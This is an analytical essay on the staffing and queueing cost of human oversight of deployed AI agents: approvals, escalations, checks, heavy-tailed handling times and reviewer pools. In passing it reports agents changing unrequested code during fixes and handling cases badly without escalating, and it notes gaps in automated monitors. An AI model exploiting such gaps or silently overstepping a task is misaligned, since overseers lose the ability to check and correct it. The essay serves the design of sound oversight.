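# Will rare hard cases dominate the cost of overseeing deployed AI agents?

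## What oversight costs, and what it would mean for hard cases to dominate

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most agents that companies now deploy run on large language models and use software tools to write code, answer customers or process documents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, notes that self-driving cars run on the same loop of planning, acting and observing, though for one narrow purpose. It also lists the concern that oversight "saturates", meaning that agents act faster than people can step in.

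Oversight here means the work of reviewers, meaning anyone who answers a deployed agent's questions or approves, checks or corrects what it does. Most cases take a reviewer a moment to settle, but a few take hours. If those few account for most of the effort, an organisation that plans its staffing around the typical case will have too few reviewers, and speeding up the typical case won't help much. Whether they do depends partly on evidence and partly on what one decides to count.

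### Three forms of oversight

In the first form, a person approves a step before the agent takes it. Coding agents, which write and run software, have relied heavily on this kind of approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed a permission prompt before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of those prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. The company has since switched new sessions on several paid subscriptions to an automated check, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

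The weakness of step approval is that the number of steps grows much faster than the number of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if every action gets the same depth of review, the burden rises in proportion to the number of actions. If 100,000 tasks take twenty steps each and a reviewer spends five seconds on each step, the review takes nearly 2,800 hours, even if none of the tasks is hard. In practice, people seem to give up on step approval as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggested that the number of steps was one reason for the difference.

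The second form is answering requests for help. The agent works alone until something stops it, and then a person supplies what is missing. In Claude Code, the most common reason for such a stop was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing credentials or access (12%). These must take different amounts of the person's time, since pasting in a password takes seconds and choosing between two designs may mean reading a lot of code. Requests can also come from outside the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that the designers set in advance, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. Remote assistance for robotaxis also belongs to this form.

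The third form is checking finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers talked about this form most. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they put effort into instructions and joint planning beforehand, largely to make the later checking easier. They also complained that when they send code back to have a fault fixed, the agent may change other things too, so they have to read the whole thing again. One case can turn into three or four readings. A final check can also miss errors, since Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that some don't show up in the output at all.

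Most deployments use more than one form of oversight. The automated check in Claude Code makes step approval more like answering requests, since a person now sees mainly the cases the check could not settle. Step approvals and requests are both escalations, which are any cases passed from an agent to a person or from a junior reviewer to a senior one.

### Counting the hours

However cases reach reviewers, the same multiplication gives the working time:

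reviewer hours = tasks × share escalated × mean handling time

Handling time is the time a reviewer spends working on a case, excluding the time the case waits for someone to pick it up.

As a running example, suppose an organisation's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a week and escalate 3% of them, or 3,000 cases, to reviewers. The median handling time is 2 minutes. These figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. If every case took exactly 2 minutes, review would take 100 hours a week, or about two and a half full-time people.

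The 3% figure is somewhat doubtful because real shares vary enormously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's own disclosures that people there read about 0.0001% or less of the records of internal agent activity. Some of any escalated share is also wasted on false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would generate about 1,000 of them a week in the running example, a third of the caseload.

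Simulations of oversight use the same multiplication. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a study of checks on American food-assistance payments, a caseworker spends 5 minutes on each item the AI flags. Changing this to 2.5 or 10 minutes changed the cost of AI-only review in direct proportion. But every flag in that model takes the same time to check, whether or not it is correct, so the model can't represent a hard case. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) focuses on the other two terms. Its simulated agents raise more escalations per completed work item as flaws in the code accumulate, and escalations the staff can't clear carry over to the next work period.

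Changing one of these terms can change the others. When an organisation escalates a larger share of cases, reviewers tire and approve things faster, so handling time falls but review gets worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this feedback and finds that the safest escalation rate is below 100%. The result comes from a modelled reviewer, though the mechanism seems plausible.

### Mean, median and heavy tail

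The identity needs the mean, and the running example supplies only a median. The gap between the two is where hard cases come in.

Suppose a reviewer handles ten cases, which take 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 80 minutes. The median is 2 minutes, and the 90th percentile, the time that nine in ten cases do not exceed, is 4. The mean is 10 minutes, longer than nine of the ten cases took, because the longest case accounts for 80% of the 100 minutes. Someone who watched only the first nine cases would have no reason to expect one that takes 80 minutes, and multiplying the median by ten would give a budget of 20 minutes for 100 minutes of work.

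A hard case here is one that takes many times the median handling time. Handling times have a heavy tail when such cases are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total time. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, illustrates the difference a heavy tail makes by comparing height and wealth. American men average 5 feet 9 inches and most are within 10 inches of that, so no individual can make much difference to the combined height of a crowd. Wealth varies by orders of magnitude, so one very rich person can own more than everyone else in the room combined. The textbook definition is stricter, requiring the tail to fall more slowly than any exponential curve, and the book warns that research communities use the term differently. Handling times can't meet the strict definition indefinitely, because there is a limit to how long a reviewer will spend on a case.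 For a budget, the tail only needs to be heavy over the range of times that occur, from seconds to perhaps some days.

Data on agents already show wide gaps of this sort. In the Claude Code logs from around the turn of 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was more than 45 minutes, about sixty times as long. But these figures measure the agent's running time, and a reviewer may need ten seconds to accept the result of a 45-minute run.

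Suppose that 1% of the 3,000 escalated cases in the running example take 4 hours each and the rest take 2 minutes. The 2,970 easy cases take 99 hours in total and the 30 hard ones take 120, so the weekly total rises from 100 hours to 219. The median is still 2 minutes, but the mean rises to about 4.4 minutes.

### Rare kinds of situation and long cases

Writers on self-driving cars often refer to "the long tail", but they usually mean something else by it, namely the many odd situations a car might meet, each of them rare. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that people use the phrase loosely, without a formal definition. They think the real problem, whatever the shape of the distribution, is that dangerous situations are rare and vary enormously, so a system gets little data from which to learn any of them.

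In slides for a NASA workshop, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) supposes that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and that its makers test it for a billion miles. If the surprises come in 100 kinds, each kind turns up about ten times in testing and the engineers can, with luck, fix them all. If they come in 100,000 kinds at the same total rate, testing turns up only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

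That arithmetic leaves out how long a surprise takes to sort out. A robotaxi might stop for a parade float of a kind it has never seen, and a remote reviewer might clear it to go round in ten seconds. An AI agent that handles insurance claims might escalate the same sort of disputed claim every day, and each one might take an afternoon to resolve. If each of a hundred thousand rare kinds of case took 2 minutes, the oversight hours would have no heavy tail.

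The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* opens with a problem of size, a fire insurer that a few enormous claims will ruin, and moves on to a problem of variety, a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact badly. The discussion below the essay makes the distinction explicit by attributing most practical long-tail problems to the combined frequency of many unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. Size and variety can be connected, because an unfamiliar situation has no standard answer and so may well take longer to handle. Establishing that link requires evidence from handling times, since a count of unfamiliar situations doesn't show how long each one took.

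### Four senses of "dominate"

Hours are the most natural thing to count. In the ten-case list, one case dominates, taking 80% of the hours. In the running example with its added tail, the hard 1% of cases take 55%.

Measuring waiting time can give a different answer from measuring labour, because one hard case can delay many easy ones. Suppose a single reviewer starts a four-hour case at nine o'clock. Ten agents ask for help before ten, each needing 2 minutes of the reviewer's time, and all of them sit idle until after one. The hard case used 4 hours of labour and caused more than 30 hours of delay. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, though they don't attribute that to hard cases in particular.

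A third cost is keeping staff in reserve who aren't needed in an average week. Long cases can make this reserve necessary, but so can many short ones arriving together. The same authors imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff normally get through about 50 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster, but the size of the reserve would still depend on how many alerts arrive at once, even if each is simple.

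Errors also cause harm, which may be almost unrelated to handling time. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classed only 0.8% of agent actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person can approve an email in two seconds, and a wrong approval may do more damage than all the mistakes in the four-hour cases combined.

So anyone who claims that hard cases dominate needs to say which cost they mean. Hard cases can also make up a large share of a cost without that cost being high. The table keeps the 30 four-hour cases from the running example and changes only the number of easy cases.

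| Situation | Easy cases (2 minutes) | Hard cases (4 hours) | Total hours | Hard cases' share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example with a tail | 2,970 | 30 | 219 | 55% |
| An automated check settles nearly all easy cases | 30 | 30 | 121 | 99% |
| Agents escalate ten times as many easy cases | 29,700 | 30 | 1,110 | 11% |

In the second row hard cases have taken over almost completely, and the organisation is much better off, provided the automated check is sound. In the third they have faded to a minor item and the bill has grown fivefold. Any tool that clears away easy work will push the hard share towards 100%, so a rising share may simply be a sign that the tool works. (The definition of a hard case needs a fixed yardstick here, the original 2-minute median. Measured against the median of whatever remains, the four-hour cases would start to look ordinary.)

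### Cases that nobody flags

The identity includes only the cases that reach a reviewer. In the running example, 97,000 tasks a week don't reach one, and some of those may be hard cases that the agent handled badly without stopping. Pistillo and colleagues note that automated monitors have coverage gaps and sometimes fail, and that no company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. They propose planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

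Finding unflagged cases also takes reviewer time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for claiming that a type of task needs no review: the number of finished tasks audited without finding a fault must reach 3 divided by the highest tolerable error rate. An organisation that can tolerate one bad result in a thousand must audit 3,000 tasks. At 2 minutes each, that takes 100 hours, as much as the total weekly review time before hard cases were included. The rule applies to each type of task separately, so an organisation with twenty types would need 2,000 hours. A long list of rare types therefore does add to reviewer time, even if no single audit is hard. The audits need not recur every week, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises repeating such evaluations whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, which happens often for many deployed agents.

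## How a few long cases can take most of the hours

The 219-hour week in the running example is calculated from an invented split between 2-minute and 4-hour cases. Real handling times would fill the range in between, and the total would depend on how quickly cases become rarer as they get longer. Statisticians usually describe such data with a Pareto or lognormal curve. Reviewers can need very different numbers of hours for two logs with the same median handling time, depending on which curve fits and how wide it is.

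### The Pareto curve

A Pareto distribution has a shortest possible time, m. The fraction of cases that last longer than some time x is

(m/x)^a

The exponent a is the tail index. With an index of 1, doubling the time halves the number of cases that last at least that long, and with an index of 2, it cuts the number to a quarter. The lower the index, the larger the share of the total time the longest cases make up.

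Their share takes a few steps to work out. Let t be the time that only a fraction p of cases exceed. Setting (m/t)^a equal to p gives t = m × p^(−1/a). The cases beyond t follow a Pareto curve of their own, with the same index but with t as the minimum. Any Pareto mean is a/(a − 1) times the minimum, provided a is above 1, so the mean of these long cases is t/m times the overall mean. Multiplying that ratio by the fraction p gives

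share of hours taken by the longest fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

The longest 1% of cases take 10% of the hours at an index of 2, 22% at 1.5 and 66% at 1.1. The 80/20 rule corresponds to an index of about 1.16.

At an index of 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Even slightly above 1, the results are unrealistic. Suppose the 3,000 weekly cases in the running example follow a Pareto curve with an index of 1.1 and the usual 2-minute median. The expected total is about 586 hours a week, and nearly half of it comes from cases that each take longer than a 40-hour working week. Fewer than one of these cases would arrive per week on average, but they would average 440 hours each. No organisation would let a reviewer spend eleven weeks on one escalation, so a Pareto curve with an index this low could describe review times only up to a day or two.

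### The lognormal curve

Handling times are lognormal if their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve. Two numbers fix the whole distribution: the median, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, written s here. When s is 1, about two-thirds of cases lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median in either direction. When s is 2, the factor is 7.4. Brown and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, use the standard formula for the mean, which amounts to

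mean = median × e^(s²/2)

The mean rises quickly as the spread widens, because the formula squares s. The table shows the running example with two different spreads and the same 3,000 weekly cases and 2-minute median.

| | Narrow spread (s = 1) | Wide spread (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean handling time | 3.3 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Time that 1% of cases exceed | 20 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Total for the week | 165 hours | 739 hours |
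| Share of hours taken by the longest 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Fraction of cases that takes half the hours | 16% | 2.3% |
| Cases over ten times the median | 1.1% of cases, 10% of hours | 12% of cases, 80% of hours |

The shares come from a distinction that Feitelson, in *Metrics for Mass-Count Disparity*, draws between counting items equally and weighting each by its size. One can pick a case at random, or one can pick a minute of reviewers' time at random and ask how long a case it belongs to. For a lognormal, weighting by time moves the bell curve of logarithms to the right by s² and leaves its width alone. With the wide spread, the median case takes 2 minutes but the median minute of work belongs to a case of 109 minutes. With the narrow spread, it belongs to a case of about 5. The share of the longest fraction p is then

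share = Φ(s − z)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point with a fraction p above it. For the longest 1%, z is 2.33.

Both spreads meet the textbook definition of a heavy tail, but they require very different budgets. To get through the week, a manager can budget two-thirds more than the median with the narrow spread, but needs more than seven times the median with the wide one.

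In the wide version, whether rare hard cases dominate depends on what counts as rare. The longest 1% of cases take 37% of the hours. Cases more than ten times as long as the median take most of the hours, but one case in eight is that long, and a reviewer would see several every day.

### Automating the easy cases

Suppose a tool settles the shortest 80% of cases and leaves 600 a week for people. With the narrow spread, this saves 72 hours a week, or 44% of the total, and leaves 93 of the original 165. With the wide spread, it saves a similar amount, 91 hours, but that is only 12% of the total, and 648 hours remain.

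With the wide spread, shortening the longest 20% of cases by a seventh would save as much time as removing all the others. Better diagnostic records, or an agent that explains why it stopped, might plausibly achieve that. With the narrow spread, the longest cases would have to shrink by more than three-quarters to save as much as removing the others.

A tool that settles the shortest 80% of cases saves fewer hours than one that settles any other 80%. If it settled 80% at random, it would save about 80% of the hours, however much the cases vary in length. Real tools presumably fall in between, because the cases that are easy for software only partly overlap with the ones people settle quickly. The number of cases cleared is therefore a poor guide to the hours saved. An organisation would need to know how long people used to spend on the cases that the tool now takes.

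### Why small samples mislead

To find out which spread it has, an organisation must time some cases, and a short log usually gives too low a mean. In the invented split, 1% of cases take four hours and the true mean is 4.4 minutes. A manager who times 50 cases has a 61% chance of including no hard case, and will then report a mean of 2 minutes. If the sample includes exactly one, the mean is 6.8 minutes, so no sample of 50 can give a mean near 4.4. If many managers did this, their estimates would average out to the right figure, but most would be too low.

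The manager needs to time about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one hard case, by the same arithmetic as the rule for auditing finished tasks. With the narrow lognormal spread, timing about 170 cases is enough to estimate the mean with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of 10% of the mean. With the wide spread, it takes about 5,400 cases, nearly two weeks of the organisation's entire caseload. The total for a week of 3,000 cases with the wide spread would also typically differ from the 739-hour average by about 100 hours, even if nothing about the agents changed.

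If handling times really are lognormal, a better method is to estimate the centre and spread of their logarithms and put both into the formula for the mean, as Brown and colleagues do. For 100 cases with the wide spread, this would cut the standard error from about 73% to about 35%. However, it assumes that the longest cases follow the curve that fits the rest. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with the ones maintainers fix, offers some evidence on such assumptions. It used three different curves to model when software projects fixed known bugs, and all three predicted too few late fixes. The exponential curve fell short by 11.6%, the more flexible Weibull by 8.8% and the lognormal by 3.9%. The study measured time in bug-fixing commits, so it doesn't bear on handling times directly, but a staffing plan that underestimated long cases in the same way would allow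 too few hours.

A single entry can matter too. Feitelson analysed nearly 450,000 processes from a university server and removed one logged at 341 hours, because the next longest had run for 29 hours. That was probably right, but about 45 processes accounted for half of the remaining computing time, so removing that one entry would have changed the mean noticeably.

### What a time limit changes

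Suppose reviewers must stop work on any case after an hour. With the narrow spread, the limit affects about one case a week and saves almost no time. With the wide spread, it cuts short about 134 cases a week and reduces the weekly total from 739 hours to 416. The longest 1% of cases then take 7% of the hours, down from 37%. A four-hour limit would affect only 25 cases a week and still save 156 hours.

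The limit saves time only if the unfinished cases don't become work for someone else. A disputed insurance claim that a junior reviewer drops after an hour still needs an answer, and if a senior reviewer starts over, the limit has added hours. Still, any limit makes the mean time per case finite, even for a Pareto curve with an index below 1.

Time limits can also affect the data. Brown and colleagues excluded the few calls that lasted more than an hour, which is a reasonable way to treat outliers but removes the cases at issue here. If an organisation already limits how long its reviewers spend on a case, you can't tell from its log how long the hardest cases would have taken.

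### Computing jobs

The most extreme tails in the research literature come from machines. *Exploiting Process Lifetime Distributions for Dynamic Load Balancing* (Harchol-Balter and Downey, 1997) reports the processor time of more than a million processes on academic Unix computers. Above one second, the times closely followed a Pareto curve, with a tail index between 0.8 and 1.3 depending on the machine. Typically, fewer than 4% of processes ran for more than two seconds, yet these used more than 60% of the processor time. Many earlier studies had assumed an exponential curve, which fitted these data badly.

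They also found that a process which had already run for some time had about an even chance of running for as long again. If review behaved like that, the longer a reviewer had already spent on a case, the more time it would be likely to still need. In the running example, a case that has lasted an hour has a 46% chance of lasting another hour with the wide lognormal spread, and a 6% chance with the narrow one.

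Computing work in Google's data centres is even more concentrated. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi et al., 2020) analysed jobs from 2019 on Borg, the system that assigns Google's computing work to machines. The largest 1% of jobs used 99.2% of the processor time, and the largest 0.1% used 93.1%. The mean job was about 24,000 times the size of the median job. Among the larger jobs, the tail index was 0.69, which is too low for the Pareto share formula, so these percentages have to come from adding up the jobs themselves.

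These figures depend heavily on what counts as a job. *Dispatching Odyssey* (Yildiz, Rolich and Baiocchi, 2025) included only work that finished successfully on one of the same eight clusters, and found that the top 0.1% of jobs used 67.6% of the processor time. That is still very concentrated, but the share used by the other 99.9% rises from 7% to about a third.

How lopsided a log looks also depends on how many trivial items it contains. Feitelson points out that a pure Pareto curve with an index between 1 and 2 is fairly even by the standards of computer data. At an index of 1.5, the shorter half of the cases still accounts for 21% of the total. In a set of Unix processes from 1994, the shorter half accounted for 1.4%. Feitelson explains that real workloads combine a Pareto tail with some other distribution, which in the Unix data included a great many tiny processes. A log of agent oversight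 could look the same if it mixed thousands of two-second approvals with a few long investigations. Deleting the approvals would make the log look much less lopsided but hardly change the total hours.

By these measures, the wide spread in the running example is a little less extreme than the spread in the 1994 Unix data, where 1.6% of processes used half the processor time.

### Calls, software tasks and bug fixes

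Human work looks different, at least where someone recorded the working time. Brown and colleagues studied calls at a bank in the last two months of 1999. The calls lasted 201 seconds on average, with a median of 124, and their lengths were very nearly lognormal. Putting the mean and median into the formula gives an s of about 1, the narrow spread, and s is between 0.9 and 1.1 for each of the four types of call. At that spread, the longest 1% of calls take about 9% of the time.

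In the same records, 7% of calls from earlier in the year lasted less than ten seconds, and the manager discovered that some employees were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The study attributes this sort of behaviour to pay schemes that put too much weight on short calls. Reviewers whose employer rewards them for speed could similarly distort a log of handling times by approving hard cases without reading them.

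Software work is closer to what a reviewer of AI agents does. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) covers 61,817 tasks for which developers logged their working minutes, excluding interruptions. In the project with the most tasks, which included safety-critical components, much of the work was inspecting requirements, designs and code that others had written. Working times in that project fit a mix of two exponential distributions, which has a lighter tail than a Pareto or lognormal distribution. Good management may be part of the reason. The teams' coaches told developers to keep tasks small enough to finish two to four a week, told inspectors to work for no more than two hours at a time, and treated any task still open after a couple of weeks as a problem to look into.

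*A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes about 10,000 tasks from a company that wrote insurance software. The tasks took from under an hour to hundreds of hours, a range the paper puts at two orders of magnitude. That matches the narrow spread, where the 99th percentile is about 100 times the 1st, rather than the wide spread, where it is about 11,000 times. Here too the tail had been trimmed, because the company usually split very large requests into smaller tasks before anyone started on them. An organisation that oversees agents may not be able to do this, because people usually can't tell how big a hard escalation is until they have started on it.

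Studies of bug fixing can show a wider spread than this, but in calendar time rather than hours of work. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) found that developers of Eclipse, a widely used programming tool, fixed about half of its bugs within 100 hours but took 1,238 hours on average. That mean is twelve times the median, a larger ratio than in even the wide spread, though the study reports that the tail was much thinner than a power law. The hours run from one event in the bug's history to another, and nobody was working on the bug for most of them. *Studying the Fix-time for Bugs in Large Open Source Projects* (2011) notes that a bug that needs little effort can stay open for a long time because its developer is overloaded or because it has low priority.

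*An Empirical Study on the Capability of LLMs in Decomposing Bug Reports* (2025) still used elapsed days to measure developers' effort, and concluded that the question needed a finer-grained study. In the CESAW project where working times had a light tail, the number of working days for which tasks stayed open followed a power law, so the two measures can differ widely. Calendar time is not always so skewed. In *Predicting Bug-Fixing Time*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues found that the slowest fix in one project at the software company CA Technologies took 21 times as long as the median. Among a few thousand bugs, the longest case would be about 30 times the median under a narrow lognormal distribution, and about 1,000 times under a wide one.

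The recorded human work is much less heavy-tailed than the computing jobs, so the narrow spread is the better starting guess for human review. It is only a guess, because none of these workers was overseeing an AI agent.

Mixing different kinds of case could widen the spread a lot. At the bank, calls from potential customers averaged 115 seconds and calls for help with its internet service averaged 401. Agents may produce bigger gaps. Suppose 90% of escalations are permission requests with a median of 1 minute and 10% are broken pieces of code with a median of 1 hour, each kind with the narrow spread. The code cases then take 87% of the hours, although neither kind has an unusual tail. A manager could budget for that by timing the two kinds separately, without having to model rare events.

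## Waiting times and spare reviewers

An organisation with enough reviewers to cover an average week's hours can still keep its agents waiting, because cases arrive at irregular times and a long one delays those behind it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the delay from handling times and utilisation (the share of reviewers' available time spent on cases). When there are few reviewers, hard cases account for a much larger share of the delay than of the reviewing hours.

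### One reviewer

Suppose a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and finishes each one before starting the next. Cases arrive independently, at a steady average rate. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average time a case waits before the reviewer starts on it:

mean wait = U/(1 − U) × average of (handling time)² / (2 × mean handling time)

Here U is the utilisation. The square appears because a longer case delays more cases and delays each one for longer. A four-hour case lasts 120 times as long as a two-minute one, so about 120 times as many cases arrive during it, and each waits about 120 times as long for it to end. The four-hour case therefore causes roughly 14,400 times as much delay. The factor U/(1 − U) accounts for the chance that the reviewer is busy and for the cases already in line.

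In the invented split, where 1% of cases take 4 hours and the rest take 2 minutes, cases wait an average of 4.4 hours for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time. If every case took the mean of 4.4 minutes, the reviewer would work the same hours, but the average wait would be 9 minutes. The wait depends on the squares of the review times, and the hard cases account for more than 99% of the sum of those squares, compared with 55% of the hours.

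The two lognormal versions of the running example differ even more. At 80% utilisation, the mean wait is about 18 minutes with the narrow spread and about 27 working hours with the wide one. The wait is 90 times as long, although the mean handling time is only 4.5 times as long. With the wide spread, the longest 1% of cases take 37% of the hours and contribute 95% of the sum of squared handling times, compared with 9% and 37% with the narrow spread.

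| Utilisation | Mean wait, narrow spread | Mean wait, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 80% | 18 minutes | 27 hours |
| 90% | 40 minutes | 61 hours |
| 95% | 85 minutes | 128 hours |

The top row may be the most surprising. *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, by Harchol-Balter and Scully, begins with engineers who can't understand why a system that is mostly idle has long delays. The usual reason is that job sizes vary, and a reviewer who is free for four hours in every five could have the same problem.

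A tool that saves reviewers time on average can therefore lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) compares doing a task by hand, which takes about an hour, with checking an AI draft, which takes half an hour. In 15% of cases, the check misses an error that later causes extra work, averaging a little over two hours. Including that work, the AI route averages 0.85 hours per task, 15% less than working by hand. But if one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. The AI route has the shorter wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when staff working by hand would be close to overloaded. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but any organisation that logs its rework could run the same comparison.

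Time limits reduce waiting times proportionally more than they reduce the reviewer's hours. A four-hour limit on the wide version cuts the reviewer's hours by 21%. If cases keep arriving at the same rate, it also cuts the mean wait from 27 hours to about 1.4. As before, this assumes someone else can take the unfinished cases.

The 27-hour average should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on very rare cases. Half of the sum of squares in the wide version comes from cases that take more than 99 hours. Only about one case in 32,000 is that long, so a single reviewer would meet one roughly every five years. The average wait would be much shorter than 27 hours in most years and far longer in a year with such a case. Heyman made this point about web file transfers in *Performance implications of very large service-time variances* (2000). He compared two distributions of transfer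 times that nearly coincided up to 100 times the mean. At 80% utilisation, the long-run average wait was 322 times the mean transfer time for one and 30,008 times for the other. He concluded that engineers shouldn't plan around the long-run average when variances are very large, because the queue takes too long to settle to it.

For some agents, a percentile of the wait matters more than the mean. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, notes that an escalation is too slow if the wait outlasts the period in which someone can still easily undo the action. If that period is an hour, a mean wait of 20 minutes is not enough to show that the oversight works, because a few waits could still last much longer than an hour.

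### Many reviewers, one queue

The basic quantity for a team of reviewers is the workload, which is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the mean handling time in hours. It equals the average number of reviewers who are busy. The wide version produces 739 hours of work in a 40-hour week, a workload of 18.5, so 19 reviewers could in principle keep up. Suppose the organisation employs 24, so their utilisation is 77%.

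The mean wait depends heavily on how the 24 reviewers organise the queue. If each had a separate queue, with cases assigned at random, the one-reviewer formula would give a mean wait of about 22 hours. If they all draw from one queue, the mean wait is probably a matter of minutes. A common approximation, which takes the answer for exponential handling times and scales it up for the extra variability, gives about 12 minutes. This is only a rough guide, because *On the inapproximability of M/G/K*, by Gupta, Harchol-Balter and colleagues, proves that no formula based only on the mean and variance can be accurate for every distribution. But even a large error would leave the wait well below 22 hours.

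Pooling works because a long case blocks one reviewer and leaves the other 23 free for the next cases. With separate queues, a case can wait behind a four-hour investigation while another reviewer is idle. The benefit depends on every reviewer being able to handle every case. Bartolucci and Vivo observe that the bottleneck is often a small group of specialists or senior staff. If only three people in an organisation can judge a hard case, the pool for those cases is three, however many other people it employs.

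### How many spare reviewers

The usual guide to staffing a shared queue is the square-root rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain in detail:

reviewers = R + β√R

R is the workload and β sets the quality of service. If there were always a free reviewer, the number of cases in progress would vary around R with a standard deviation of √R, so β is the number of standard deviations above R that the staff can handle. With 24 reviewers and a workload of 18.5, β is about 1.3. If handling times were exponential, about one case in six would have to wait.

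Under the rule, larger teams need proportionally fewer spare reviewers. At the same β, a tenfold increase in workload raises the number of spare reviewers from 5.5 to about 17, rather than to 55. In the narrow version of the running example, where the workload is only 4.1, the rule gives seven reviewers, so nearly three of them are spare.

The margin depends on the workload and not directly on how widely handling times vary, so hard cases enlarge it mainly by adding to the total hours. At ordinary levels of service, they add much more to the hours than to the margin. Removing the longest 1% of cases from the wide version would reduce the workload from 18.5 to 11.6 busy reviewers and the margin from 5.5 to 4.4 spare ones.

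*Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (Li and Goldberg, 2017) proves that queue lengths under this kind of staffing still grow with the square root of the team's size when handling times have infinite variance. But very long queues are much more likely than with a light tail. With a light tail, the probability of a queue falls exponentially with its length. With a Pareto tail index of 1.5, it falls exponentially with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length only doubles the exponent.

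In *On Large Delays in Multi-Server Queues with Heavy Tails*, Foss and Korshunov (2012) worked out how such a wait usually comes about when the team takes cases in order of arrival. For power-law-like tails, the number of long cases typically needed at the same time is the number of reviewers minus the workload, with the workload rounded down. With 24 reviewers and a workload of 18.5, that number is six. Five long cases leave 19 reviewers, who can just keep up with the rest, but a sixth leaves only 18, and the backlog grows.

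The backlog grows slowly at first. Eighteen reviewers with enough work for 18.5 fall behind by about half an hour of work every hour, which adds less than two minutes per hour to the wait. The six long cases would have to overlap for nearly a 40-hour week before new cases waited an hour.

Each additional spare reviewer divides the frequency of long waits by some factor. Suppose the cases long enough to cause a given wait become ten times rarer when the length of that wait doubles. If six such cases must coincide to cause the wait, a wait twice as long is roughly a million times rarer. With only 20 reviewers, two such cases are enough, and a wait twice as long is only a hundred times rarer. Foss and Korshunov also give the exact condition for a finite mean wait. If case lengths follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, the mean wait is infinite for one reviewer and becomes finite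 only when it takes at least three simultaneous long cases to overload the team.

The result describes extreme waits under power-law-like tails, so it doesn't strictly cover the lognormal example. In that example, cases longer than a working week make up about 1.1 of the 18.5 workload. 18 reviewers can handle the remaining 17.4, so blocking six reviewers might not start a lasting backlog. Here too, though, a team with several spare reviewers can probably cope with any single hard case, and its worst delays probably come from hard cases that overlap.

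### Choosing the next case

The waits so far are for reviewers who take cases in order of arrival. A single reviewer can minimise the average time from a case's arrival to its completion by always working on the case with the shortest remaining handling time, pausing the current one if a shorter case arrives. This holds for any sequence of arrivals. The rule helps most when handling times vary widely, because short cases no longer get stuck behind long ones.

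With several reviewers, the rule is good but not optimal. *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* (Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter, 2018) shows that it approaches the best possible average as utilisation nears 100%, and *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (Grosof and Hurtado-Lange, 2025) presents a rule that beats it at every level of utilisation. Computer systems still rarely use it. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) gives three reasons: operators don't know how long tasks will take, they fear that large tasks will never finish, and pausing a task adds overhead. All three apply to people reviewing AI agents, perhaps the first most of all.

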